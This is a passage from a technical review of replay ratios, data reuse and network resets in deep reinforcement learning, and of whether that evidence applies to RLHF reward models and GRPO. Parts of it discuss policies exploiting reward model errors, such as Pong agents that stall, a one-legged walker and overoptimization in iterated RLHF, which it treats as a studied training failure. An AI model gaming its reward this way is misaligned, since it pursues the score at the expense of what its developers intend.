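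Divergence can ruin training even without a high replay ratio. On tasks that involve controlling a simulated dog, an ordinary SAC agent did no better than random even with resets, while the normalized agent performed well at one update per step. Hussing and colleagues suggest that tasks with small, uninformative early rewards are especially prone to divergence.

### Networks that stop learning

A third explanation is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn from new data after long training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms that do not always occur together: units stop responding, weights grow too large, and the rank of the features falls, meaning that the network represents its inputs in fewer independent ways. This explanation fits the buffer experiment, where an old network failed to learn from data that was enough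 for a new one.

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these symptoms from value divergence in 612 training runs. They used critics with 2,048 units per layer and no normalization, a design chosen because it often fails. At a replay ratio of 16 in HalfCheetah, a running task, more than three quarters of the units in the critic's last hidden layer were dormant, meaning they produced almost no output. The agents kept improving anyway, and their value estimates stayed bounded.

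In the walking task Walker2d, 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds diverged at a replay ratio of only 4. Growth in the value estimates over the first 10,000 training steps predicted fairly well which runs would diverge, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fraction of dormant units scored 0.38. A fall in rank after learning began predicted divergence about as well as value growth. However, in a separate set of 24 runs that diverged, rank changed noticeably in only 14, typically about 500 steps after the values had started to climb, so the change in rank may be a symptom of divergence.

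This comparison favors value growth as an explanation, because Bu and colleagues count a run as failed only when its loss or value estimates explode, not when it stops improving. Dormant units may still hurt performance, since resetting the critic improved the HalfCheetah agents in all six paired runs.

Divergence depended heavily on the size and design of the network. Standard critics with 256 units per layer and smaller batches kept their values bounded in Walker2d even at a replay ratio of 16, at least for 40,000 steps. At a ratio of 4, 17 of 32 runs with large critics diverged, but none of 32 did with layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer. The normalized agents still ended with a lower median return, so a stable critic does not guarantee a better policy.

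### Higher ratios that work

Some newer agents benefit from high replay ratios without resets. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a network that standardizes its inputs, gives them a direct linear path to the output, and applies layer normalization before the final layer. With this network, SAC's performance on difficult humanoid and dog tasks rose steadily as the replay ratio increased from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, and adding resets improved it further. BRO, another large agent built for high ratios, learned nothing useful without resets at any ratio tested.

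This result may not hold generally. *FIRE* (2026), citing a later paper, reports that SAC with SimBa failed to improve beyond a replay ratio of 1 without resets. Results may depend on the tasks.

Training settings also need to change with the ratio. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising and lowering the learning rate early in training improved two Atari agents at high ratios. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured more systematically how the best settings depend on the ratio. They found that both the batch size and the learning rate should shrink as the ratio rises. With suitable settings, the amount of experience D needed to reach a given level of performance follows a power law in the replay ratio σ:

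D = D_min + (c / σ)^α

The constants c and α are fitted to experiments. D_min is the minimum amount of experience the task requires, no matter how many updates the agent makes. The table applies the fitted formulas to Ant, a task in which SAC controls a simulated four-legged robot.

| Replay ratio | Steps of experience needed | Gradient updates | Best batch size | Average uses per transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
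| 1 | 975,000 | 1.0 million | 447 | 450 |
| 2 | 707,000 | 1.4 million | 356 | 710 |
| 4 | 541,000 | 2.2 million | 283 | 1,130 |
| 8 | 438,000 | 3.5 million | 225 | 1,800 |
| 16 | 374,000 | 6.0 million | 179 | 2,860 |

Raising the replay ratio from 1 to 8 cuts the experience needed by more than half. Doubling the ratio to 16 saves only another 64,000 steps and requires 2.5 million more updates. No ratio can reduce the requirement below about 270,000 steps. Because the best batch size shrinks as the ratio rises, a 16-fold increase in the ratio raises the number of uses per transition only about sixfold.

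When Rybkin and colleagues instead used the same settings at every ratio, agents needed more data, especially at higher ratios. Some of the harm people attribute to high replay ratios may therefore come from using settings that suit low ones.

However, an agent that reaches the target performance and then collapses would still count as a success under the power law. Rybkin and colleagues measured how soon an agent first reaches the target, after smoothing each learning curve so that it never falls. Some of their runs on a different set of tasks also used resets.

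### When the targets are the problem

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, extended this work to networks of different sizes and found overfitting that does not come from memorizing data. They varied the width of the critic from 256 to 4,096 units and the replay ratio from 1 to 8. Larger batches lowered the TD error on training data for every network. But increasing the batch size eventually raised the error on held-out transitions in small networks, and did so in large networks only at much larger batch sizes.

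The large networks had lower errors than the small ones on both training and held-out data. This is evidence against memorization as the cause, because large networks can memorize more and should have done worse. Fu and colleagues call the small networks' problem TD-overfitting. They argue that a small critic cannot adjust its value for one situation without also changing it for others. Fitting one target more closely therefore distorts the estimates used as targets for other transitions.

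They tested this by training a second, passive critic to reproduce the main critic's targets without influencing them. When the main critic was small, the passive critic had a high error on held-out transitions, whatever its own size. When the main critic was large, even a fairly small passive critic predicted its targets well on held-out transitions. The quality of the targets thus mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them.

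Fu and colleagues also fitted a joint formula for the experience needed with a replay ratio σ and a network of N parameters:

D = D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

The terms for the replay ratio and the network size are added together, so a network that is too small needs extra experience even with unlimited updates. Agents that used extra computation only for a higher ratio needed on average 26% more experience than agents that divided it optimally between the two, while those that used it only for a larger network needed 11% more. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a larger network and a modest increase in the replay ratio. The best balance varied between tasks, and many combinations worked almost equally well.

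### What remains for reuse to explain

A direct test of reuse would train a critic many times on a few transitions with correct targets that never change. Any decline in the critic's accuracy on fresh transitions would then have to come from repetition. None of these experiments did this, but their results can still be used to roughly separate the effects of repetition from those of incorrect or changing targets.

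Value divergence depends on bootstrapping. In the example with one weight, if the target were fixed at its initial value of 1.98, w would settle there however many updates followed. Repeated updates make w grow only because each one also raises the next target. The network and the optimizer determine how easily this happens, which is why normalization can prevent it without reducing the number of updates. TD-overfitting also requires targets that the critic produces, and a larger network reduces it.

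The decline that Li and colleagues found on recorded data is the best candidate for a failure caused by reuse itself. They removed differences in data collection, limited divergence through normalization, and still saw held-out error rise with the replay ratio. But their critics were trained on targets that kept changing, so part of that decline may be TD-overfitting. Loss of plasticity is harder to attribute to reuse itself, because a high replay ratio increases both the number of updates and the number of times the targets change.

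## Whether the replay-ratio evidence applies to human feedback

Preference labels are scarce, like an agent's experience, and developers reuse both. It is tempting to read the failures at high replay ratios as a warning about RLHF. The argument by analogy goes like this:

1. Many updates on little data damage value networks.
2. A reward model trained on few labels is in the same position as a value network trained on little experience.
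3. A policy finds the reward model's errors and exploits them.
4. Therefore, the more often training reuses each label, the worse the exploitation becomes.

Many updates often damage value networks, but developers can prevent much of the harm. *R2R2* (2026), a study of intensive data reuse in deep RL, notes that standard algorithms usually keep the replay ratio at 1 to avoid overfitting, while newer ones use ensembles or normalization to reach about 20. Gao and colleagues showed that policies also exploit reward errors, though reuse need not be the cause. For example, the DPO policies trained on Reddit summaries got worse before any label had repeated. The argument from replay ratios therefore depends mainly on how closely a reward model resembles a value network.

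### How reward models differ from value networks

Bootstrapping lets a value network's errors grow exponentially, whereas a preference label never changes. Repeated training on the same label can still widen the gap between two scores, but the gap grows more and more slowly. In Zhu and colleagues' table of scores, a gap of five points takes about 7,600 passes, and a gap of ten would take about 1.1 million. At the same learning rate, the one-weight critic in the earlier example of value divergence would reach about 10^32 after 7,600 updates.

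Value divergence and TD-overfitting therefore have no counterpart in ordinary reward model training. Plain overfitting could carry over, such as the rise in held-out error that Li and colleagues measured on recorded data. But SAC uses the average transition hundreds of times at a replay ratio of one, whereas the language model developers discussed so far made between one and five passes over their labels.

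Reward models for text also start from a pretrained language model, while deep RL agents usually start from random weights. A pretrained network already represents much of what separates a good answer from a bad one, so it needs fewer updates to learn from labels. Pretraining does not prevent memorization, as Verhoeven and colleagues found, and it may make a network less adaptable. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) trained small language models in two stages, over more than 450 runs. A longer first stage gave the second a better starting point, but the loss then fell more slowly during that stage, which they relate to loss of plasticity. Their second stage was further pretraining on text such as code or mathematics, on a far larger scale than reward model training, so the result is only a reason for caution.

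However, a reward model's errors are harder to correct than a value network's. When a value network overrates an action, the agent tries it, receives the true reward and stores the result, and later updates lower the estimate. A frozen reward model keeps giving an overrated response the same high score. Policy training makes that response more common, and no later observation corrects the score. A reward model may therefore overfit less than a value network, but each of its errors does more damage.

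### Control tasks learned from preferences

Experiments with simulated robots and Atari games offer a closer comparison, because they combine preference labels with deep RL. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues first trained the reward predictor for 200 passes over the initial labels, before the agent began training. They then kept training the predictor while the agent played, typically processing one label for every 10 steps of play. A run lasted 50 million steps and used about 5,500 labels, so the predictor used each label roughly 900 times on average. This is as much reuse as many deep RL agents make of their experience.

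Christiano and colleagues took strong precautions against overfitting. They tuned a penalty on large weights and averaged three predictors, each trained on its own random resample of the labels. They also used batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained the Atari predictor only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would have enough influence.

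With these precautions, the agents made substantial progress on most of the seven games. On Pong and BeamRider, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. Developers can therefore reuse labels heavily in small networks and still get good results, at least when they regularize the networks and keep adding labels. The experiments did not compare different numbers of passes, so some harm from reuse may have gone unnoticed.

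Collecting all the labels at the start caused clear failures. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. These runs had nearly as many labels as the successful ones, and the labels came from the game's true reward, so human error cannot explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the shift in the agent's behavior, which left the predictor capturing only part of the true reward, with no new labels to correct it.

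In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) reused the agent's experience as well as the human labels. They trained agents with SAC on batches of up to 1,024 transitions. At the largest batch size, even one update per step would use each transition about 1,000 times on average. But the reward model changes during training, so rewards stored in the replay buffer come from older versions of the model. If an early version gave a movement a reward of 2 and the current one gives it −1, the agent would keep learning from the outdated 2.

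The PEBBLE algorithm recomputes every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. On a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, relabeling significantly improved performance with the same 1,400 labels. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE agents with 1,400 labels matched SAC agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues' earlier method, rebuilt with PPO and given up to 2,100 labels, performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE's agents also explored without any reward at first, which gave the labelers more varied behavior to compare and accounts for part of the gain.

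These results show that an agent can reuse its experience heavily with a learned reward if the stored rewards are kept current. They are weaker evidence about a frozen reward model, because new labels arrived throughout training, every 20,000 steps on the locomotion tasks. The labels also came from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also observed reward exploitation in a case where there were no labels to overfit. A simulated walker earned the maximum score under a hand-written reward while using only one leg. They trained it to walk on both legs with 200 human comparisons.

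### Overfitting in a learned world model

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then train mostly on its predictions. A world model resembles a reward model more than a critic does, because a world model learns from recorded outcomes that do not change, and a policy then trains on its output many times.

Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, varied the two kinds of reuse separately. They used the MBPO algorithm to teach a one-legged robot to hop. MBPO normally makes 20 agent updates for every real step, a ratio at which ordinary SAC often fails. Raising the ratio further kept improving performance, which declined only at about 80.

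The world model was much more sensitive. By default, MBPO updates it once every 250 steps. Doubling the frequency made little difference, but increasing it fivefold or tenfold clearly lowered the agent's performance. The highest setting was one update per 25 steps, but each update is a round of training on the stored transitions, so the ratio understates how much the data is reused.

Qiao and colleagues attribute the contrast to the source of the data. The world model generates far more transitions for the agent than the real environment supplies, and its prediction errors add variety, so the agent is unlikely to overfit. The world model itself trains only on the real transitions, so its risk is greater. If the same reasoning holds for RLHF, the risk of overfitting comes from training repeatedly on the same labels, not from the policy's many reward queries themselves.

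They also checked whether poor data could explain the failure. They saved the weak policy from a run with an overtrained world model and used it to collect the starting data for a new run with the same settings. The new world model made more accurate predictions and the new agent learned faster, so the weak policy's data had been good enough to learn from. Resetting the world model improved the agents on three of four tasks, while resetting the agent made it worse on the hopping task.

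This is the best support for the analogy, since it shows that too many updates can harm a network even without bootstrapping, and that the policy then gets worse too. But part of the failure was specific to data that arrive over time. After resets, the world model fitted the transitions in its own buffer better, so the original network had apparently failed to learn newer data in addition to overfitting old data. A reward model trained once on shuffled labels doesn't have this second problem, because all its data are available from the start. Qiao and colleagues point out that overfitting to a static dataset is not primacy bias. Their result is more relevant to developers who keep training the same reward model as new rounds of labels come in.

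### Repeated prompts with checkable answers

Language models trained on mathematics problems make it possible to study repetition without a learned reward. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each problem and computes an advantage for each:

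advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. GRPO has no critic, so it has no value estimates that could diverge.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fixed the total number of problems used in training, counting repeats, and varied how many times each problem was repeated. If the total were 50,000, for example, a run could use 2,000 problems 25 times each or 500 problems 100 times each. The policy generated new responses each time a problem was used. Every run kept the same mix of difficulty and presented easier problems first.

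Accuracy on held-out problems did not fall significantly with up to 25 repetitions, but overfitting was clear at 100. More repetition always meant fewer distinct problems, so the experiment does not show whether 100 repetitions would also be too many for a larger collection. It covers only mathematics, and the limit could differ in other fields.

In a more extreme experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem, a short algebra question about wind pressure. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave only slightly higher accuracy, 75.2%.

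Each training step used 1,024 new responses to the training question. The policy was answering it almost perfectly before step 100, yet its average accuracy on six test sets rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Signs of overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses, when the policy began mixing correct calculations with meaningless multilingual text in its answers to the training question. Its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

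The model cannot have learned that much mathematics from one problem. The untrained model could already do most of the required steps, and part of the improvement came from putting answers in the expected format. Encouraging more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised MATH500 accuracy to 63.4%. The gain was also much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose accuracy rose from 40.8% to 45.8%. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can tolerate extreme repetition of a prompt, but it gives only weak support for replacing a varied collection of prompts with a single one.

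### Reusing the responses themselves

In these experiments the policy wrote new responses each time it returned to a problem. Reusing old responses would save more time, since generation can take about 80% of training time, according to *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026). But the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that most methods discard new responses after a few gradient steps.

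Old responses become misleading because they show what an earlier policy would write. PPO and GRPO partly correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its original one, and they limit the influence of ratios far from 1. Small changes multiply over a long response, so if each of 300 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the whole response becomes about 20 times as probable.

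Reusing samples for a few extra updates seems to do little harm. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that PPO performed about as well when it used each sample eight times as when it used each sample once. Reuse was riskier for a method that trains the policy to imitate its own best responses. That method lacks PPO's correction for samples from an older policy, so reuse pulls the policy back toward the version that generated them.

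Making more updates per round of generation can be harmful even with the correction. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number from 4 to 16 and found lower average accuracy with all three algorithms tested. Every run had 1,600 updates, so the runs with 16 updates per round had 100 rounds of generation instead of 400, and the policy learned from responses that were further out of date.

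*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) shows that old responses can remain useful for many updates, but not that a policy benefits from using the same response repeatedly. It generated one fixed set of responses and trained only on those. Small batches gave 1,259 updates and an average accuracy of 44.2% on five mathematics tests, while large batches gave 157 updates and 41.9%. Multiplying the number of updates by the batch size gives about 40,000 in both cases, so each run apparently went through the set once. Occasional new responses still helped.

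Deep RL agents depend on experience replay, but it needs changes before it works for language models. When Tian and colleagues mixed in a fixed share of responses from the previous step, training slowed and ended at a lower accuracy. Their full system, which controls how old the reused responses can be, processed up to 2.06 times as much data in the same time, with comparable or better accuracy. Some of that speed came from better hardware scheduling.

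Other methods also limit the use of old responses. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, delete responses after a set number of steps and favor those with large advantages. Their method beat both ordinary GRPO and simple replay on mathematics for three model sizes. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the standard method of replaying the most informative experience fails when applied directly to language models. Its own method reduces each response's priority exponentially with age.

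The problem in these studies is mainly outdated data, but a preference label does not become less accurate when the policy changes. *ArCHer* (2024), which trained language model agents with a learned critic, reports something closer to the deep RL failures. Learning was unstable when the replay buffer held only the latest 48 attempts at a task, and larger buffers made it more stable. *ArCHer* attributes the instability to overfitting on limited data and compares it to primacy bias. The replay-ratio evidence therefore seems most relevant to language models trained with a critic.

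### Why repeating a prompt is safer than repeating a label

Revisiting a prompt produces new information if the reward is correct, because the policy generates new responses each time. With eight responses per visit, 25 visits produce 200 newly checked answers. By contrast, 25 passes over a preference label train the reward model on the same judgment each time, including any mistake in it.

A correct reward also automatically stops driving policy updates on a problem once the policy has solved it. When all eight responses are correct, they have the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are zero. This happens on 43% of visits to a problem if the policy is right 90% of the time, and on 92% of visits if it is right 99% of the time. Other terms in the training objective can still change the policy in these cases.

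Scores from a reward model almost never tie. If four of eight responses score 4.00 and the other four score 4.01, GRPO's formula gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers were wrong and half were right. If the 0.01 difference comes from a quirk of the labels, training reinforces that quirk each time it repeats the prompt. The safety of repeating prompts therefore depends on how accurately the reward scores the new responses.

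Wang and colleagues changed the recorded answer to their single training problem to test the effect of a wrong reward. The table gives the best MATH500 accuracy reached in each run.

| Recorded answer | Did the policy learn to give it? | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7, the correct answer | Yes | 73.4% |
| 12.8, the slightly inaccurate original | Yes | 74.8% |
| 4, wrong but sometimes guessed | Yes | 57.0% |
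| A large wrong number, never guessed | No | 64.4% |

The policy did worse when it could earn rewards for a wrong answer than when it earned no rewards. All four runs still beat the untrained model's 36.0%, partly because the training objective also encouraged varied output. A single mistaken answer is an extreme case, since a reward model learns from thousands of labels that are mostly right. But the experiment used the same prompt, model and algorithm throughout, and the outcome depended on whether the reward was correct. The 25 repetitions that Tan and colleagues found harmless should therefore not be used to decide how many times to train a reward model on the same human labels.

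## Keeping the data and resetting the networks

A reset returns some or all of a network's weights to their starting values but keeps the data collected so far, so the network learns from the same data again. Deep RL researchers use resets to keep reusing experience after the old network has stopped benefiting from it.

A reset removes the effects of earlier updates on the weights, such as memorized examples, inflated value estimates and units that no longer respond. It usually also clears the optimizer state, the running averages of recent gradients that Adam uses to choose each step. It does not correct errors in the data. If arm 3 wins its only comparison in Zhu and colleagues' bandit example, wiping the table of scores helps only temporarily, because training on the same label pushes the new score toward infinity again. Resets are therefore useful when the data are sound and the problem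 is in the network.

### Resets at different replay ratios

Nikishin and colleagues had already shown that a new agent could learn from a failing agent's replay buffer. They applied this by resetting agents several times per run while keeping the buffer. For SAC, they reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, which learns control tasks from images, they reset the last three of seven layers at the same interval. For SPR, an Atari agent, they reset only the final layer, every 20,000 steps.

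The table gives interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs and average the rest. The Atari scale sets random play at 0 and a human tester at 1. The control tasks have a maximum score of 1,000.

| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks with image input | 569 | 762 |

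Each number comes from the best settings Nikishin and colleagues found for that agent, and the best settings differed with and without resets. SAC did best without resets at one update per step, and best with resets at nine. Its gain of 155 points therefore depends on heavier reuse of the data as well as on the resets. Holding the other settings fixed gives a clearer picture:

| Replay ratio | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
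|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At a ratio of 1, resets seemed to lower the score, although the confidence intervals overlap. At 32, they more than doubled it. Even with resets, the agent did worse at 256 than at 32, so resets allow more reuse, but not an unlimited amount.

Resets reduce how many times the current network has trained on old data. For example, a run might last a million steps at a replay ratio of 32, with 256 transitions per batch and a buffer that keeps everything. Without resets, the final network has trained on a transition from step 1,000 about 57,000 times and one from step 800,000 about 1,800 times. If the last reset comes at step 800,000, it has trained on both about 1,800 times. Over the whole run, the early transition is still used about 57,000 times, but most of those uses trained networks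 that were later reset.

Nikishin and colleagues also tested which part of the procedure matters. Resetting only the optimizer state had almost no effect, since Adam's averages refresh within about 1,000 updates anyway. DrQ benefited just as much when each reset restored the exact weights it had started with, so the original starting values were not to blame. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset was very harmful and forced the agent to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, agents on an easy running task recovered within a few thousand steps. At 32 updates per step, that is still on the order of 100,000 updates, so recovery requires a lot of computation even though it takes little new experience.

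Standard protections against overfitting did not work as well. A penalty on large weights lowered SAC's score from 501 to 412, and dropout lowered it to 219. However, *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that weight decay, a similar penalty, did about as well as periodic resets on Atari. The paper's own method, ReDo, which restarts only the units that have stopped responding, outperformed both.

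Resets help DrQ partly by repairing a failure that reward models do not have. When DrQ's value estimates diverged, they stayed far too high for hundreds of thousands of steps, and a reset gave the agent another chance to find a stable solution. A reset could still erase labels that a reward model has memorized, but the model would start memorizing them again on the next pass through the data.

### More updates, more resets

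If SAC resets its networks every 200,000 steps, it makes 200,000 updates between resets at a replay ratio of 1 and 6.4 million at a ratio of 32. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, tied resets to the number of updates instead. They argue that a high replay ratio uses up a network's plasticity before the agent has collected enough data. An agent that resets every 400,000 updates, for example, does so every 400,000 steps at a ratio of 1 and every 100,000 steps at a ratio of 4.

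With this schedule, D'Oro and colleagues could make about ten times as many updates as usual and substantially improve performance on Atari and simulated control. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, lists 128 as the highest replay ratio they reported. It also describes an agent that combines two kinds of normalization and scales reliably to a ratio of 5 without resets.

Resets did not remove the need for new experience. In a thread about the paper, D'Oro (2023) explains that an agent can make some, but not too many, of its updates offline, using only stored data, and that even a tiny amount of new data matters. A reward model trained on a fixed set of labels is entirely offline, so the results at a ratio of 128 are not evidence that resets would let it make many more passes over those labels.

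*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to a larger network. Its agent, BBF, reached an interquartile mean of 1.045 on the same 26 Atari games after about two hours of play, compared with 0.631 for D'Oro and colleagues' agent, SR-SPR. BBF makes eight updates per step and resets every 40,000 updates, or every 5,000 steps. Each reset gives the final layers new random weights and moves the earlier, image-processing layers halfway toward random values, compared with 20% of the way in SR-SPR.

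BBF did worse without resets or with the milder ones. But the larger network, weight decay and several other changes contributed to its lead over SR-SPR too. One of these changes helps the network recover from a reset. Right after each reset, BBF computes its value targets from rewards up to ten steps ahead, then shortens this to three over the next 10,000 updates. Longer targets carry information about rewards back faster, while shorter ones eventually give more accurate values.

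The advantage of resets may depend on how scarce experience is. When Schwarzer and colleagues extended the runs from 100,000 steps to a million at a replay ratio of 2, SR-SPR's lead over SPR, the agent it builds on, faded.

### Avoiding the drop after a reset

An agent that has just reset all its networks behaves almost randomly until it relearns from the buffer. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but it could be dangerous in a self-driving car. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) train several agents on a shared buffer and reset them in turn, so at least one experienced agent is always available.

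At every step, each agent proposes an action. The critic that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value Q of each proposal, and the system chooses agent k's action with a probability proportional to

e^(β · Q(s, a_k) / Q_max),

where Q_max is the highest of the estimates, and β here controls how strongly the choice favors high values. The paper prints the scaling by β the other way up, but a larger β would then make the choice more random, which contradicts its experiments. Suppose this critic gives the experienced agent's action a value of 80 and the newly reset agent's action a value of 72. At β = 50, the system chooses the new agent's action less than 1% of the time. At β = 0, it would choose it half the time.

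With two agents, Kim and colleagues nearly eliminated the performance drops after resets on a humanoid running task at β = 300, whereas a single agent fell back to its initial performance each time. The pair also beat single agents, both with and without resets, at replay ratios of 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from having an ensemble, but the resets helped too, since the ensemble did worse in grid-world tasks without them. Training two agents roughly doubles the computation.

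They also tested three navigation tasks in which a robot is penalized for unsafe behavior. Ordinary resets slightly improved the robot's returns but sharply increased its penalties during training, because it forgot which states to avoid. The ensemble achieved higher returns with much lower penalties. Drops in performance after a reset matter less for a chatbot, because developers can wait until training has finished before releasing it.

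### Four rounds of RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the closest RLHF counterpart to these experiments. They repeated the whole RLHF process four times with language models and compared ways of carrying labels, reward models and policies from one round to the next.

The policy had 410 million parameters and started as a model fine-tuned on example answers. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled them. A proxy reward model with 70 million parameters then trained on the labels for five passes, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Wolf and colleagues measured the gold reward on 2,000 held-out prompts every 300 steps. They ran eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. They also tried a proxy with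 160 million parameters.

The KL penalty was very weak, at β = 0.0001. A divergence of 200 nats lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points, so the penalty did almost nothing to stop the policy from exploiting the proxy. The policy did exploit it in the first round, and beyond about 200 nats the gold reward fell sharply and became negative.

Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on only the newest labels, on a constant-size sample from all rounds, and on all the labels pooled. By the fourth round, all three methods prevented the collapse at high divergence. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling came second, slightly ahead of using only the newest labels. Ensuring that the sample included every prompt exactly once made little difference.

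Old reward models can also carry information forward. The policy could train against the newest model alone, against the average or lowest score from all models so far, or against a single model with their averaged weights. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or the weights gave no clear advantage over using the newest model. With the larger proxies, using the average or the lowest score had, by the fourth round, come close to the results of pooling the labels.

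Restarting each round from the fine-tuned base was the most robust option. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the base improved every round with the same method of sampling labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy generates, so a better reward model helps little when those responses are nearly identical.

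A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. This steadily improved the average result and benefited from a larger reward model, but it did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most. It also performed worse than restarting from the base throughout. Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might catch up after more rounds, because a policy that always restarts has to make all its progress within one round.

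These results resemble the buffer experiment in deep RL. An overoptimized policy was a poor starting point, but labels on its responses helped train a reward model for a restarted policy. That policy restarted from a language model that could already answer prompts and had never been trained against a faulty reward, whereas a SAC agent restarts from random weights.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Because averages can hide large errors on a few responses, Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round the distributions became less similar again at high divergence, most rapidly in the first.

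More rounds would not necessarily close the gap. The process stops changing once retraining the reward model on responses from a policy optimized against it produces the same reward model. Existing theory guarantees that repeated retraining reaches this point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally violates this condition.

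### More labels or fresh reward models

Pooling reuses old labels and increases the number of labels. It also leads to more reward model updates, because every configuration made five passes in batches of 32. The table compares the options in the fourth round.

| Labels used | Total | From the first round | Reward model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 1,000 | 0 | 156 |
| Sampled from all rounds | 1,000 | 250 | 156 |
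| Pooled | 4,000 | 1,000 | 625 |

The sampled set is the same size as the newest-only set but has 750 old labels in place of 750 new ones, so comparing them separates the effect of reuse from that of quantity. The policy did slightly better with the sampled set. Old labels were therefore about as useful as new ones in this setup, though the difference is small and the newest-only configuration had only four seeds. Pooling did better than either, so most of its advantage probably came from having more labels or more updates. The datasets are also very small. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 labels crosses the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found, so it could matter much more than going from 100,000 to 400,000.

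Restarting the policy may explain why old labels stayed useful. Each new policy begins by writing the kind of responses that the first round's labels cover, then moves toward those that later rounds cover. A policy that continues from the previous round no longer writes the first kind, so a sample with more recent labels might work better for it, but Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

They also trained a new reward model in every round, from the same base and with a new output layer. With pooling, a first-round label is used in 20 training passes over the four rounds, but no single network makes more than five. The result therefore supports reusing labels across rounds, but it isn't evidence about making 20 passes with one network. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, kept training the same reward predictors as new labels came in.

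One could test whether the fresh start matters by pooling the labels and comparing a reward model trained from scratch each round with one that keeps its old weights, giving both the same number of passes per round. Qiao and colleagues' results with overtrained world models suggest that starting fresh helps.

Pooling human labels would also carry old mistakes into every new reward model. Wolf and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because the gold model supplied all the labels. If a labeling team misunderstood its instructions in the first round, a developer might do better to drop that round's labels than to keep pooling them.

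### Resets during a single policy run

Developers can also reset a policy while it trains against one fixed reward model. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch and colleagues do this gradually, using a running average of the policy's weights. After each update, the average moves a small step toward the current policy:

average ← η · average + (1 − η) · policy

At regular intervals, the method sets the policy to this average and then resets the average to the initial model. The policy loses only part of its progress, whereas restarting it from the initial model would erase all of it.

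The second step keeps the policy from slowly drifting far from the initial model over many resets. Suppose each update moves the policy one unit further from the initial model, η is 0.99 and a reset comes every 100 updates. The first reset brings the policy back from 100 units to 37. The next two leave it at 61 and 76, and later ones approach a limit of about 102. Without resets, the policy would be 1,000 units away after 1,000 updates.

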